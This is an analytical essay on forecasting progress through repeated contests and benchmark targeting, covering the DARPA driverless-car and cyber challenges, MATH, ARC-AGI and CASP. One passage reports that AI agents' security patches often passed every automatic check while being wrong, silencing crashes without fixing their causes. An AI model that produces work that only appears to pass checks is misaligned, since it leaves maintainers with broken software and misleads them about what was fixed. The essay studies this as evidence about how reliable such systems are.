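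## What DARPA challenges show

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, has run several contests in rounds a year or two apart. If the task stayed roughly the same, comparing rounds shows how much a concentrated effort achieved in a known time. An ordinary prize leaves little record of what teams could do between the offer and the win.

### Two races in the desert

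In 2003 DARPA offered $1 million for a vehicle that could drive itself across the Mojave Desert in less than ten hours. It expected about six teams, but more than 100 applied, according to its 2006 report to Congress. On March 13, 2004, 15 vehicles set off on a 142-mile course. Carnegie Mellon University's Sandstorm went furthest, but after 7.4 miles it misjudged a sharp bend by six inches and ran aground (Carnegie Mellon, *No team finishes DARPA’s Grand Challenge, but look how far they’ve come*). Another vehicle got stuck in an embankment at about mile 7 (Nagle, 2004, *2004 Grand Challenge postmortem*). Others hit a fence or never moved.

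DARPA announced a second race the next day (DARPA, 2014) and later doubled the prize. On October 8, 2005, five of 23 vehicles finished a 132-mile course. A third contest followed in 2007, in a mock city with traffic.

| Contest | Vehicles at the start | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Grand Challenge, March 2004 | 15 | best vehicle covered 7.4 of 142 miles |
| Grand Challenge, October 2005 | 23 | 5 finished 132 miles |
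| Urban Challenge, November 2007 | 11 | 6 finished |

A forecaster in the spring of 2004 had only one result, which fit very different rates of progress equally well. Teams had worked for about a year to reach 7.4 miles. If they added the same distance every year, they would need another 17 years to reach 132 miles. If they doubled the distance each year, they would need about four years, and if they multiplied it by ten each year, they would need 15 months.

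### What changed in 19 months

Many more people worked on the problem for the second race than for the first. Applications rose from 106 to 195, and 160 came from new teams. Stanford University, which won, formed its team four months after the first race, and the team eventually had about 50 people, including engineers from Volkswagen. DARPA spent about $7.8 million on the second race besides the prize, but it did not report the teams' budgets, so the growth in effort is easier to measure in people than in money.

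The progress came from a returning vehicle as well as from new entrants. Sandstorm, which had gone the farthest in 2004 at 7.4 miles, completed the whole course 19 months later. It finished second, in seven hours and five minutes, according to Watzman.

Mechanical improvements probably mattered little, since DARPA had told teams before both races that an ordinary four-wheel-drive pickup truck could manage the terrain. Thrun, Montemerlo and colleagues (2006) explain in *Stanley* that the Stanford team therefore treated the race as a software problem. Their car, Stanley, carried five laser range finders that scanned the ground up to 25 metres ahead, and a camera with a longer range. The software turned the readings into a map of drivable ground, and used machine learning before and during the race to adapt to unfamiliar terrain.

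The lasers alone would have limited Stanley to 25 miles per hour, but the camera let it go faster. The team estimated that without the camera, Stanley would have finished in about seven hours and five minutes, the same as Sandstorm. Learned vision may therefore have decided who won, but four other vehicles finished without Stanley's software.

Testing probably mattered more. Stanford had a complete working prototype almost a year before the race and drove it repeatedly in the desert, with a person ready to take over. Thrun and colleagues measured the average distance between failures serious enough for the driver to intervene, which rose from about one mile in December 2004 to 20 miles in July 2005. The last 418 miles before the qualifying event had no such failures.

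Smaller teams improved quickly too. *2005 Grand Challenge*, by the Princeton student group PAVE, describes how the group's car failed to avoid several trash cans when DARPA officials visited in May 2005. Three months later, the car passed a second inspection without a mistake, though it covered only ten miles in the race.

The 2004 course got hard sooner than the 2005 course. In 2004 the vehicles reached mountain switchbacks within eight miles. The 2005 course started on a dry lake bed and left a steep pass with a sheer drop on one side for the end. A vehicle no better than the Sandstorm of 2004 might have gone well past 7.4 miles on the second course. The five finishes in 2005 are therefore stronger evidence of progress than the number of vehicles that covered at least eight miles, which was 21 of 23.

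### Why distance exaggerates progress

A vehicle's run ended at its first serious failure. If failures come at random, on average once every *m* miles, the chance of finishing a course of *L* miles is

e^(−*L*/*m*)

For the 132 miles of the 2005 course, this gives:

| Average distance between failures | Chance of finishing |
|---|---|
| 7 miles | about 1 in 150 million |
| 20 miles | 0.14% |
| 72 miles | 16% |
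| 140 miles | 39% |
| 418 miles | 73% |

When the average distance between failures rises from 20 to 418 miles, reliability improves 21-fold but the chance of finishing rises more than 500-fold. Because of this threshold effect, a few repairs can be enough to make finishing likely. Suppose a vehicle has one fault that occurs every 8 miles on average, another that occurs every 60, and a collection of rare faults that together occur every 300. Combined, they stop the vehicle about every 7 miles. Fixing the most common fault raises this to 50 miles, and fixing the next one raises it to 300. These two repairs take the vehicle from almost no chance of finishing to a 64% chance, although most of its abilities are unchanged.

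Stanford's test log was a much better basis for a forecast than the race result. In the seven months to July 2005, the distance between failures grew twentyfold. Extending that rate to October gives about 72 miles between failures and a 16% chance of finishing, when the only public result was still 7.4 miles. The team did better than this trend, but how much better is uncertain, because a car that averaged 140 miles between failures would still complete 418 miles without one about 5% of the time.

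The real race had easy and hard stretches, so the formula is only approximate. Stanley also had some luck. Its laser data stalled 17 times, and it swerved several times to avoid obstacles that weren't there. One of those swerves might have ended the run on a narrower stretch of road.

Distance completed also becomes a poor measure of progress once vehicles can finish the course. Over 132 miles, a car that fails every 2,000 miles looks almost the same as one that fails every two million, yet that difference determines whether anyone can sell rides in it.

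### From the Urban Challenge to paying passengers

Thrun and colleagues acknowledged that Stanley could not drive in traffic. It did not need to, because race officials paused any slower vehicle it was about to overtake. Two years later, the Urban Challenge required vehicles to obey traffic rules and deal with other moving cars. Carnegie Mellon's team won, Stanford came second, and four more teams finished.

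Someone who extended this run of successes might have expected driverless cars on ordinary streets within a few years. Google began a driverless-car project in 2009 under Sebastian Thrun, who had led the Stanford team. The project became Waymo, which opened fully driverless rides to the general public in Phoenix in October 2020, almost 13 years after the Urban Challenge. It took that long even though one of the world's richest companies was working on the problem for most of that time.

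By September 2026, Waymo offered driverless rides in 14 American cities (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). Bloomberg estimated that it had more than 1,200 vehicles in the San Francisco area, more than 900 in Los Angeles, and only dozens in some newer locations (Herger, 2026, *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*). Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California that September, according to the state regulator's data (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). Its cars drove nearly half of their miles without a passenger. The service is large but still limited to particular cities, 19 years after driverless vehicles finished a course with traffic.

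Rare events explain much of the gap between the contests and commercial service. A contest vehicle has to get through one day on a closed course. At California's 1.5 million rides a month, a fault that spoiled one ride in a thousand would affect about 50 customers a day. Engineers can fix a common fault within weeks because they see it on every test drive, but they may need to drive millions of miles to find a rare one.

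Military use also lagged. In the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2001, Congress set a goal of making a third of operational ground combat vehicles unmanned by 2015. In March 2014, the examples DARPA gave of military work on driverless vehicles were still development projects. DARPA said the effect of its contests on deployment was hard to quantify. The contests probably brought commercial service forward somewhat, if only by training people whom Google later hired, but nobody can say by how many years.

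"A vehicle finishes the course by 2006" and "the public can hail a driverless car by 2015" were separate forecasting questions. Concentrated effort achieved the first milestone within 19 months of a dismal start. Forecasting the second required estimating how reliable a commercial service must be and how quickly reliability was improving.

### The Robotics Challenge

DARPA's next robot contest, the Robotics Challenge, shows how raising the difficulty can hide progress. DARPA asked teams to build robots that could work at disaster sites while people supervised them from a distance. The tasks included driving a vehicle, opening a door, turning a valve and climbing stairs. DARPA planned three rounds so that teams could learn from each one. After strong results at the trials in December 2013, it made the final harder.

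At the trials, a robot had up to 30 minutes for each of eight tasks and a safety line to catch falls. At the final in June 2015, it had one hour for all eight, no safety line and an unreliable radio link to its operators. Three of the 23 teams completed every task, and the fastest, KAIST of South Korea, took under 45 minutes. Many other robots fell over.

A forecaster who compared only the number of tasks completed would have underestimated the improvement, because the later conditions were much harder. In the desert races, comparing only the scores would have overestimated the improvement, because the second course began more gently. In both cases, a forecaster would need the rules as well as the scores to measure the change.

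### The AI Cyber Challenge

The AI Cyber Challenge, held from 2023 to 2025, is the closest comparison with current AI. Teams built systems that find security flaws in open-source software and write patches without human help. The organisers planted flaws in copies of real programs, so they knew how many there were. In the August 2024 semifinal, DARPA (2024) tested nearly 40 systems on software such as the Linux kernel. The top seven teams each received $2 million and a year to improve their systems.

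DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) gives the results of the final. DARPA first counted 70 planted flaws and later corrected the count to 63, which raised both percentages in the results.

| | Semifinal, 2024 | Final, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws | 59 | 63 |
| Found by at least one system | 22 (37%) | 54 (86%) |
| Patched by at least one system | 15 (25%) | 43 (68%) |
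| Patched, as a share of those found | 68% | 80% |

The share of all flaws that systems patched rose 2.7-fold, mostly because they found more flaws. The chance that a system would patch a flaw once it was found rose by only about a sixth.

DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per task. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* defines a task as any successful submission, such as a patch or an input that proves a flaw exists. The seven teams spent $359,000 on computing and language models during the final, often to solve the same problems. Dividing that sum by the 54 different flaws they patched, 43 planted and 11 already in the software, gives about $6,600 per flaw. Neither figure includes the teams' two years of work.

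### The teams or the models?

Unlike the desert racers, these teams relied on a technology that other companies were improving rapidly. Finalists could use language models such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, which did not exist during the semifinal. Running the old systems with the new models would probably have produced some of the gain.

Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, studied the finalists' code and results. They also ran ordinary fuzzing, an older technique that feeds a program huge numbers of altered inputs until something crashes. Fuzzing found 34 of the 63 flaws (54%) without any language model. That is a larger share than all the semifinal systems together found in their round, which suggests that the final's flaws were easier to reach. The organisers had also chosen projects that came with ready-made fuzzing tools.

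The finalists found 22 flaws that fuzzing alone missed, or 35% of the total, and Zhang and colleagues attribute this mainly to language models. The difference was greatest in Java programs, where fuzzing found 4 of 23 flaws and the finalists found 14 more. The share of flaws found rose by 49 percentage points between rounds, so language models could account for much of the rise, but their contribution includes the teams' better use of them as well as improvements in the models.

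Other evidence favours the teams' engineering as the explanation. The team 42-b3yond-6ug relied mainly on fuzzing and spent only about $1,100 on language models, yet had the second-highest score for proving that flaws existed. Trail of Bits came second overall although it deliberately avoided the most expensive reasoning models. The winner, Team Atlanta, scored almost 80% more than Trail of Bits, largely because its system ran for the full six days while the second- and third-placed systems stopped working partway through. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a system that reliably applied basic techniques would have placed in the top three.

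The organisers changed the conditions too. For the final, they let teams run their systems on their own cloud computers and held three unscored rehearsals, which exposed bugs in time to fix them. They also stopped requiring a system to find a flaw itself to get credit for patching it.

Someone could separate these causes by running the semifinal systems with 2025 models and the final systems with 2024 models, all on the same flaws. Nobody appears to have done so, although the finalists agreed to publish their code. The full rise from 37% to 86% overstates what a year of concentrated effort achieves, because it also reflects better models, easier conditions and a different set of flaws.

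There was also a gap between contest and practical use here, though it was shorter than for cars. Cybersecurity Dive reports that by March 2026 the finalists had found 83 flaws in real software during a follow-up programme. Patches are harder to trust. When Zhang and colleagues gave two simpler AI agents inputs that triggered the planted flaws, 38% of one agent's patches and 46% of the other's passed every automatic check, but manual review showed they were wrong. Some stopped the crash without fixing its cause, and others changed what the program did. A software maintainer still has to read each patch, which limits how quickly anyone can use the systems at scale.

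### When a second attempt leaps

A poor first result is weak evidence about the second when the necessary components already exist. Before 2004, researchers had built cars that could follow roads, and teams could buy laser scanners and satellite positioning. They lacked a system that combined these parts and kept working for seven hours. Cyber teams likewise had fuzzing tools and language models before the semifinal. If a necessary component is missing, a second attempt may fail in much the same way as the first.

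Engineers also have to be able to see what went wrong. When a car runs off a bend, they have a location, a sensor log and a fault to fix. Stanford recorded all its test data and replayed it through new versions of the software. The cyber teams used their rehearsals in a similar way. If a system scores badly and nobody can tell why, the team may spend another year on the wrong problem.

Finally, the test has to be repeated soon, while the team and its funding are still in place. DARPA's 19-month gap gave teams time to rebuild a vehicle and was short enough to keep 35 of the original teams. The Google Lunar X Prize teams could not rehearse cheaply, because each full attempt meant paying for a Moon landing. But frequent repetition is not enough by itself, since the small teams in the yearly Angry Birds contest still progressed slowly.

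These conditions come from a few contests that DARPA chose to repeat, so the selection problem applies here too. Officials doubled the prize for the desert race after judging that the first one had shown promise, and they might have dropped a contest that looked hopeless.

Smaller tests between rounds can give forecasters newer and better evidence than the last headline score, which before the 2005 race was the 7.4 miles reached in 2004. At the 2005 qualifying event, which ended three days before the race, the first vehicle to try the 2.5-mile obstacle course finished it, and 22 others completed at least one full run. DARPA later found that performance at the qualifying event correlated strongly with performance in the desert.

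## What happens when laboratories target a benchmark

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, so it works like a contest that any laboratory can enter at any time without telling anyone. Benchmark targeting means training or designing a system to do well on a specific test or on tasks like it. This usually costs far less than crossing a desert or landing on the Moon, and a score can depart from its previous trend within months of a laboratory deciding to raise it.

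### How a laboratory raises a score

The most direct way for a laboratory to improve its language model's score on a test of school mathematics is to train the model on similar problems. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) calls this "training on the test task" and distinguishes it from training on the test's own questions, which researchers agree is cheating. Some laboratories mix question-and-answer examples into the text a model first learns from. The developers of Gemma and Llama 3 targeted benchmarks less directly, by choosing the mixture of training data that gave good benchmark results.

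If there are too few suitable problems, the laboratory can use a program or another model to write more. Entrants in the 2025 contest for ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, made heavy use of such synthetic data, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). If a computer can check the answers, the laboratory can also use reinforcement learning, which needs no worked solutions.

A laboratory can raise the score further without more training by using more computing power on each question. If a model has a 5% chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt, and a checker can recognise a correct solution, the model has a 92% chance of solving the problem within fifty attempts. Without a checker, the model can submit its most common answer, which helps when its correct attempts give the same answer and its wrong attempts give different ones.

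Tools also help, and so does the harness, the software that passes tasks to a model and controls what it can remember. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes letting GPT-5.6 keep its earlier reasoning and compress long histories. These settings tripled the score without a change to the model.

The last method is to test many versions and publish the best. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one, and found that Meta had privately tested 27 variants there before releasing Llama 4. If 27 equally good models each receive a noisy rating, the highest rating will on average be about two standard deviations too high, or about 20 points if the standard deviation is 10. Real variants differ in quality, so selection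 also finds some genuine improvement.

Laboratories also get data from frequent testing. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the Arena's data. When they raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mixture from zero to 70%, its win rate on a related test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, but they disclosed this and based their analysis on two million recorded comparisons.

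### Skill, format and leaked answers

A higher score can reflect real skill, familiarity with the test's format or exposure to the answers. A model that has learned algebra can use it in a physics problem. A model that has learned how to answer multiple-choice questions will do better on other multiple-choice tests, but may not have improved at the subjects tested. Leaked answers help only on the leaked questions and very similar ones.

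Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues separated the effect of format from that of leakage by asking the same questions in two ways. They used MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, to compare models trained before and after November 2023. With the usual format, in which the prompt lists four options and the model picks a letter, newer models were 6.8 percentage points ahead at equal training compute. When the researchers instead took the answer to which the model assigned the highest probability as a continuation of the question, the lead fell to 0.8 points.

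The researchers then did the reverse with a set of school science questions and a commonsense test called HellaSwag, which both normally use the continuation method. Newer models had almost no lead on either test. When the researchers reformatted the same questions as multiple choice, leads of 12.0 and 11.4 points appeared. Memorised answers can't easily explain these leads, since only the format had changed, and they came mostly from the newer models being better at multiple choice.

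Searching for copied text is not enough to rule out leaks. *BAITBENCH* (2026) lists several other routes, including paraphrased questions that escape text matching, training sets derived from the benchmark, and repeated submissions to the same hidden test. Each submission reveals a little about the hidden answers, even if nobody sees them. More careful developers now check for the first two routes. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) describes comparing 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test questions by exact wording, near-duplication and meaning.

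Gains from learning a benchmark's format count in full if the milestone is any model scoring 90% by a certain date, but they should count for little if the forecaster is using the score to judge whether a model can do a job.

### How big a leap targeting can produce

The main experiment by Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues covered 56 models with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network. They fitted the results with the equation

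accuracy = chance level + slope × max(0, log compute − threshold) + lead of newer models

Below a certain threshold of training compute, a model only guesses. At equal compute, newer models scored 7 points higher than older ones on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics. Anyone plotting these scores would have concluded that laboratories had become much more efficient at turning compute into ability.

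The researchers then gave every model the same extra training, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other tests for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. The older models improved much more than the newer ones, whose lead shrank to half a point on each test, too little to distinguish from zero. As a further check, the researchers gave this kind of training to only some of the older models. Those models then led the other older models by about 9 points on MMLU and 22 on GSM8K, and the leads disappeared when the rest were trained the same way.

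The result shows that most of the newer models' improvement came from training that resembled the test. A laboratory can add such training quickly, and it costs little compared with a model's original training. The gains could still be real, because hundreds of thousands of mathematics problems can teach real mathematics, and the older models may have gained some of that skill too.

Such training can also make a model succeed at a task it appeared unable to do. Training on 64,000 examples lowered the threshold on MMLU from 1.3 × 10²² computing operations to 5.6 × 10²⁰, a 23-fold reduction. With training compute growing fourfold a year, a laboratory relying on scale alone would have needed a little over two years to get the same effect.

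Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, used the same effect to forecast. They wanted to know when models that were still guessing on a task would begin to succeed with only a few examples in the prompt. They took partly trained copies of a model with three billion parameters, fine-tuned them (gave them extra training) on different amounts of task data, and found the point at which each set began to beat guessing. More data moved this point towards weaker models, following the curve

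*E*(*D*) = *k* × (log *D*)^*α* + *C*

Here *D* is the number of training examples, and *E* is the prediction error on ordinary text at which success begins. The other three letters are constants fitted to the data. The researchers extended the curve back to the few examples that fit in a prompt to predict when an untargeted model would start to succeed. They checked the predictions against models with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters.

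The method made successful predictions for models with up to 4.3 times as much compute on MMLU and 3.9 times as much on GSM8K, but only about twice as much on two language tests. If compute grows fourfold a year, this gives roughly a year's warning at best and six months at worst. Snell and colleagues also tried the method on a hard programming test, where the largest Llama 2 model, with 70 billion parameters, solved 0.16% of problems. They predicted that success would begin at around 325 billion parameters, but had no model of that size to test the prediction. They cautioned that fine-tuning may work less well on tasks that combine many skills.

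A low score from a model that was not specifically trained for a task is weak evidence that the task is out of reach. A forecaster can learn more by checking how much the score changes after a little relevant training.

### MATH: a forecast that missed by three years

In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of the best scores on four benchmarks at the end of each June from 2022 to 2025. One was MATH, which his group had helped create from mathematics contest problems. The best published score on MATH was then 6.9%. The median forecast was about 13% for June 2022 and about 52% for June 2025. On the last day of June 2022, Google announced Minerva, a model that scored 50.3%, close to the median forecast for June 2025.

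Google started with PaLM, its largest general language model, and trained it further on scientific papers and web pages containing mathematics. It then had the model attempt each problem many times and used the most common answer. Google's published results show what each step contributed.

| Model | Parameters | One answer | Most common answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM | 540 billion | 8.8% | not reported |
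| Minerva | 8 billion | 14.1% | 25.4% |
| Minerva | 62 billion | 27.6% | 43.4% |
| Minerva | 540 billion | 33.6% | 50.3% |

PaLM scored below the median forecast even though it was one of the largest models in the world, so the forecasters had been slightly too optimistic about how much general progress would raise MATH scores. Their large error came from not anticipating that a team would work specifically on mathematics. Training on mathematical text added about 25 points, and voting among several answers added another 17. Even the smallest Minerva, with one answer per problem, beat a general model 67 times its size.

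Most of Minerva's gain on MATH seems to have been real skill. Google's researchers removed known MATH problems from the training data and found no sign of memorisation when they changed the wording or numbers in a small sample of problems. The largest Minerva model also scored 65% on Poland's national mathematics exam, where the average student scored 57%.

In *AI forecasting one year in* (2022), Steinhardt asked whether the forecasters had done badly or progress had been surprising. He considered his own expectations somewhat more aggressive than those of a typical machine-learning researcher, yet he had still expected too little progress, so the typical researcher would have been even further off. When his group released the MATH benchmark, at least one person called it pointless because it was so far beyond what models could do. That reaction may help explain why few teams had tried it,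 and the lack of attempts kept the trend low.

One suggestion on the LessWrong page for the same post is to improve forecasts by looking at how quickly scores rose after other benchmarks first appeared. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, scores rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year. Forecasters who used such a base rate would have found a leap on MATH much less surprising, though famous cases probably make such leaps seem more common than they are.

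The next year's forecast for MATH was closer, with the result inside the predicted range. The same forecasters missed badly on MMLU, according to *AI forecasting two years in* (2023). Steinhardt had warned that their median of 72.5% was too low because a laboratory could combine Minerva's methods with a better balance between model size and training data. GPT-4 then scored 86.4%. Forecasters could apply his reasoning by listing the improvements that already work separately and asking what would happen if one team used them all.

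Forecasters did better once many laboratories were competing on the tests. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares survey medians with results at the end of 2025. The median forecast for a set of open-ended machine-learning problems was 1.1, and the result was 1.13. For fixing real software issues, the forecast was 88% and the result was 80.9%. Forecasters underestimated progress on cybersecurity tasks (62% forecast, 82% actual) and basic computer use (60% forecast, 72.6% actual), but these errors were all much smaller than the fourfold error on MATH.

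### ARC-AGI: slow years and sudden ones

François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, designed ARC-AGI in 2019 to resist targeting. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The rules differ from puzzle to puzzle, so memorising old solutions should help little. Two people who tried the private test puzzles scored 97% and 98%.

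Programs made slow progress for years. The winner of a 2020 contest solved about 20% of the tasks, and the record was still only around a third in early 2024. Larger language models barely helped; GPT-4o solved about 5%. In June 2024 Chollet and the entrepreneur Mike Knoop launched ARC Prize, which offered more than $1 million. ARC Prize announced a record of 39% that month and one above 40% in July. By the end of the year the best entry reached about 55%. The record rose by about 20 points in six months, after rising by less than 15 in the previous four years.

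OpenAI then outscored all the contestants. On December 20, 2024, ARC Prize reported that a preview of OpenAI's o3 model had scored 75.7% on hidden puzzles at a cost of about $20 each. With 172 times as much computing power, it scored 87.5%. If costs rose in proportion, the higher-scoring run cost more than $3,000 a puzzle, and ARC Prize later thought the true figure might have been much higher.

OpenAI had also trained this version on 75% of ARC-AGI's public training puzzles. The rules allowed this because the puzzles are meant for training, but it makes the score a poor measure of how a general model would do without preparation. OpenAI said the o3 it released in April 2025 had no such training. That model scored 53% at its medium setting, but it also used less computing power, so the difference in training data may not explain all of the drop of more than 20 points. Even 53% was far above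 GPT-4o's score, which suggests that much of the improvement didn't depend on targeting the benchmark.

ARC Prize had meanwhile introduced a harder version, ARC-AGI-2, on which the released o3 scored about 3%. At least two ordinary people had solved each of the new puzzles. According to ARC Prize (2025), the main advance that year was the "refinement loop", in which a system drafts an answer, tests it and revises it. The company Poetiq built one that had GPT-5.2 write a program for each puzzle, run it and fix the errors. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* reports that one observer doubted this would transfer to practical work. Poetiq replied that the puzzle solver was specialised but the larger system behind it was meant for general use.

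By November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 had scored 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2, according to the results table on ARC Prize's website.

Scores rose even faster on the third version, ARC-AGI-3. It consists of small games with no instructions, and a system gets full marks only if it finishes every level in no more moves than a typical first-time human player. Chollet (2026) reported that people could solve all the games, while the best AI systems scored below 1% in March. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* describes an analysis of 160 attempts by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which both still scored below 1%. GPT-5.6 reached 7.78% on July 9, and GPT-6 scored 99.95% on September 2.

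From the official scores of 0.51% in March and 7.78% in July, a forecaster could have predicted a score of 100% in early 2030 by assuming linear growth, or in mid-October 2026 by assuming constant exponential growth. The exponential forecast's date was only six weeks too late, but two data points gave little reason to prefer that forecast, and it could not show what was driving the scores.

Better harnesses drove part of the rise. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% with the standard harness, which lets a model keep only the notes it writes. With an adapter that preserved its internal reasoning between moves, it scored 99.9% and cost less to run. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports similar gaps for later models.

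| Model | Standard harness | Highest score ARC Prize lists |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.95% |
| Gemini 4 Argon, October 2026 | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, November 2026 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |

A harness built for a benchmark's games can greatly raise a model's score. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) had models write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happened in the game, and use it to plan their moves. GPT-5.6, which they didn't retrain, scored 13.33% on the public games with the official harness and 95.35% with theirs. But anyone could study these games in advance, and when a run scored below 80, they reran the game with a stronger model or setting and kept the higher score.

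GPT-6 Astra's standard score is still about eight times GPT-5.6's official score from two months earlier, so the models must have improved too. GPT-6 Astra needed fewer moves than the median human tester on 96% of levels. Outsiders can't tell how much of the improvement came from general progress and how much from practice on similar games, because the scores don't show what OpenAI trained the model on.

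### Protein structure: a leap on a blind test

A protein is a chain of smaller molecules that folds into a particular shape, and for decades biologists wanted to predict the shape from the chain. Since 1994 they have tested their methods every two years in a contest called CASP. The organisers collect proteins whose shapes laboratories have measured but not yet published, and contestants submit their predictions before publication, so leaks are very unlikely. Skill at the format is not much of a concern either, because the score measures how closely the predicted shape matches the real one.

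DeepMind first entered CASP, a protein structure prediction contest held every two years, in 2018 and won with AlphaFold. AlphaFold produced good structures for 24 of the 43 hardest targets, compared with 14 for the next best entry. In a blog post that December, Mohammed AlQuraishi, a biologist who worked on the same problem, compared the result with the earlier trend and judged that the field had advanced by about two contests' worth in one. That is about four years of progress in two. The discontinuity was therefore about two years, well short of the ten that AI Impacts requires to count one as substantial.

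On CASP's scale of 0 to 100, the best median scores for the hardest targets stayed at roughly 40 or below from 2006 to 2016. DeepMind's AlphaFold raised this to just under 60 in 2018, and its redesigned successor, AlphaFold 2, reached 87 in 2020. A forecaster who extrapolated the gain from 2016 to 2018 would have predicted a 2020 score in the high 70s. One who treated that gain as a one-off jump and returned to the old rate would have been about 25 points too low. These differences are approximate because the targets change each time.

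AlQuraishi also thought the academic researchers working on structure prediction might number in the low hundreds, while DeepMind's team had about ten people. The academics worked in dozens of separate groups that competed for grants and publications. DeepMind put its ten people on one system, with engineering support and more computing power than most of the groups had. Counting everyone in the field would therefore have made the problem look more thoroughly contested than it was. As in computer Go, the best comparison is with the largest single team.

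AlphaFold built on academics' discovery that parts of a protein that change together during evolution often touch in the folded shape, and it was trained on structures that biologists had spent decades measuring. Both the discovery and the structures were public before 2018, so a forecaster could have known that the problem was ready for a larger effort. But the forecaster would have had difficulty foreseeing AlphaFold 2, because its design was largely new.

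### Checks a forecaster can run

The simplest way to check for leaked questions is to test models on new ones. In 2024 the data company Scale AI wrote more than a thousand problems in the style of GSM8K and gave them to models that had done well on the original. Some scored up to eight percentage points lower on the new problems, while the best models' scores fell little. To guard against leaks, ARC Prize recognises only scores on its hidden test set. A gap between public and hidden scores suggests a leak if both sets are equally hard. GPT-5.6 scored almost twice as high on the public games of ARC-AGI-3 as on the hidden ones, but the hidden games may be harder.

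A sister benchmark, which tests similar skills but which nobody has targeted, helps show whether a gain is confined to one test. Comparing raw scores can still mislead if one test is harder. ARC Prize gave a 2025 award to a tiny model with seven million parameters, built for grid puzzles, that scored about 45% on ARC-AGI-1 but only 8% on ARC-AGI-2. Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes another small model that scored 44% and 7%. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, a general model, had a similar drop, from 53.5% to 10.3%. ARC-AGI-2 is much harder for everyone, so the specialised models did about as well on it as one would expect. They are still narrow, since they can do nothing except grid puzzles.

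The best check is to plot scores on the sister test against scores on the targeted one for several ordinary models, then see whether the new system falls below their line. A laboratory may also have targeted both tests, particularly if both are well known.

Scores are easier to compare at equal compute when a contest limits resources. Entrants in ARC Prize's contests use fixed hardware, and ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* describes a budget of $50 for 120 tasks, or about 42 cents each. Under limits of this kind, the winning score on ARC-AGI-2 rose from 24.03% in 2025 to 91.25% in 2026, so higher spending per puzzle can't explain the rise.

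Effort also grew in the number of entries, which rose from 15,154 in 2025 to 98,208 across two contests in 2026. Teams could start from better free models, whose training doesn't count toward the limits. In *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, Frieder (2026) describes compressing an open model with 176 billion parameters to run on four modest graphics processors, where it scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard. Frieder attributes the score to many combined choices in design and training rather than to any single component. Faisal mentions a model with only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, that scored 35.69% on the same leaderboard. That is higher than the previous year's winning score on the private leaderboard, which suggests that methods improved even without a large general model.

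The most informative check is to give old and new models the same task training, as Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues did. If the new model's lead disappears, it came from preparation, but if it survives, the new model probably has a broader advantage. Outsiders can do this only with models they can fine-tune, so to study a closed model they have to substitute an open one of similar general ability.

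Forecasters can use the same experiment to anticipate a large jump in scores before any laboratory has targeted the test. They train a current open model on a few hundred to a few thousand relevant examples, use majority voting to choose its most common answer across many attempts, and measure how far the score rises. In 2021 this would have required a substantial research budget, but not Google's largest model. The smallest Minerva model, trained with far less compute than GPT-3 was in 2020, scored 25.4% on MATH with majority voting, about twice the median forecast.

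## Putting effort into the forecast: a worked calculation

For many goals, a forecaster can't run a cheap trial to see how far concentrated effort would move the score. The forecaster can still make a rough estimate from how much effort a team would add and how fast effort was already growing. The estimate is in years of ordinary progress, the unit that AI Impacts uses for discontinuities. The forecaster can then combine it with the chance that a team starts at all.

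### The effort formula

Suppose that performance rises with the logarithm of effort, so that each doubling of effort adds the same number of points:

performance = *a* × ln(effort) + constant

If effort grows at a steady rate *g*, performance rises by *a* × *g* points a year, which looks like a straight line on a chart. The rate is continuous, so *g* = 0.2 means growth of 22% a year and *g* = 1.5 means growth of about 4.5-fold. A team that multiplies effort by *m* adds *a* × ln *m* points. Dividing this gain by the yearly rate gives

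years gained = (ln *m*) ÷ *g*

The constant *a* cancels, so the forecaster doesn't need to know how many points each doubling of effort adds. If *m* is 20 and *g* is 0.2, the team brings forward 15 years of progress. If *g* is 1.5, the same team brings forward only two years, because the field would soon have reached that level of effort anyway. Contested measures usually attract fast-growing effort, which is one reason their trends break less.

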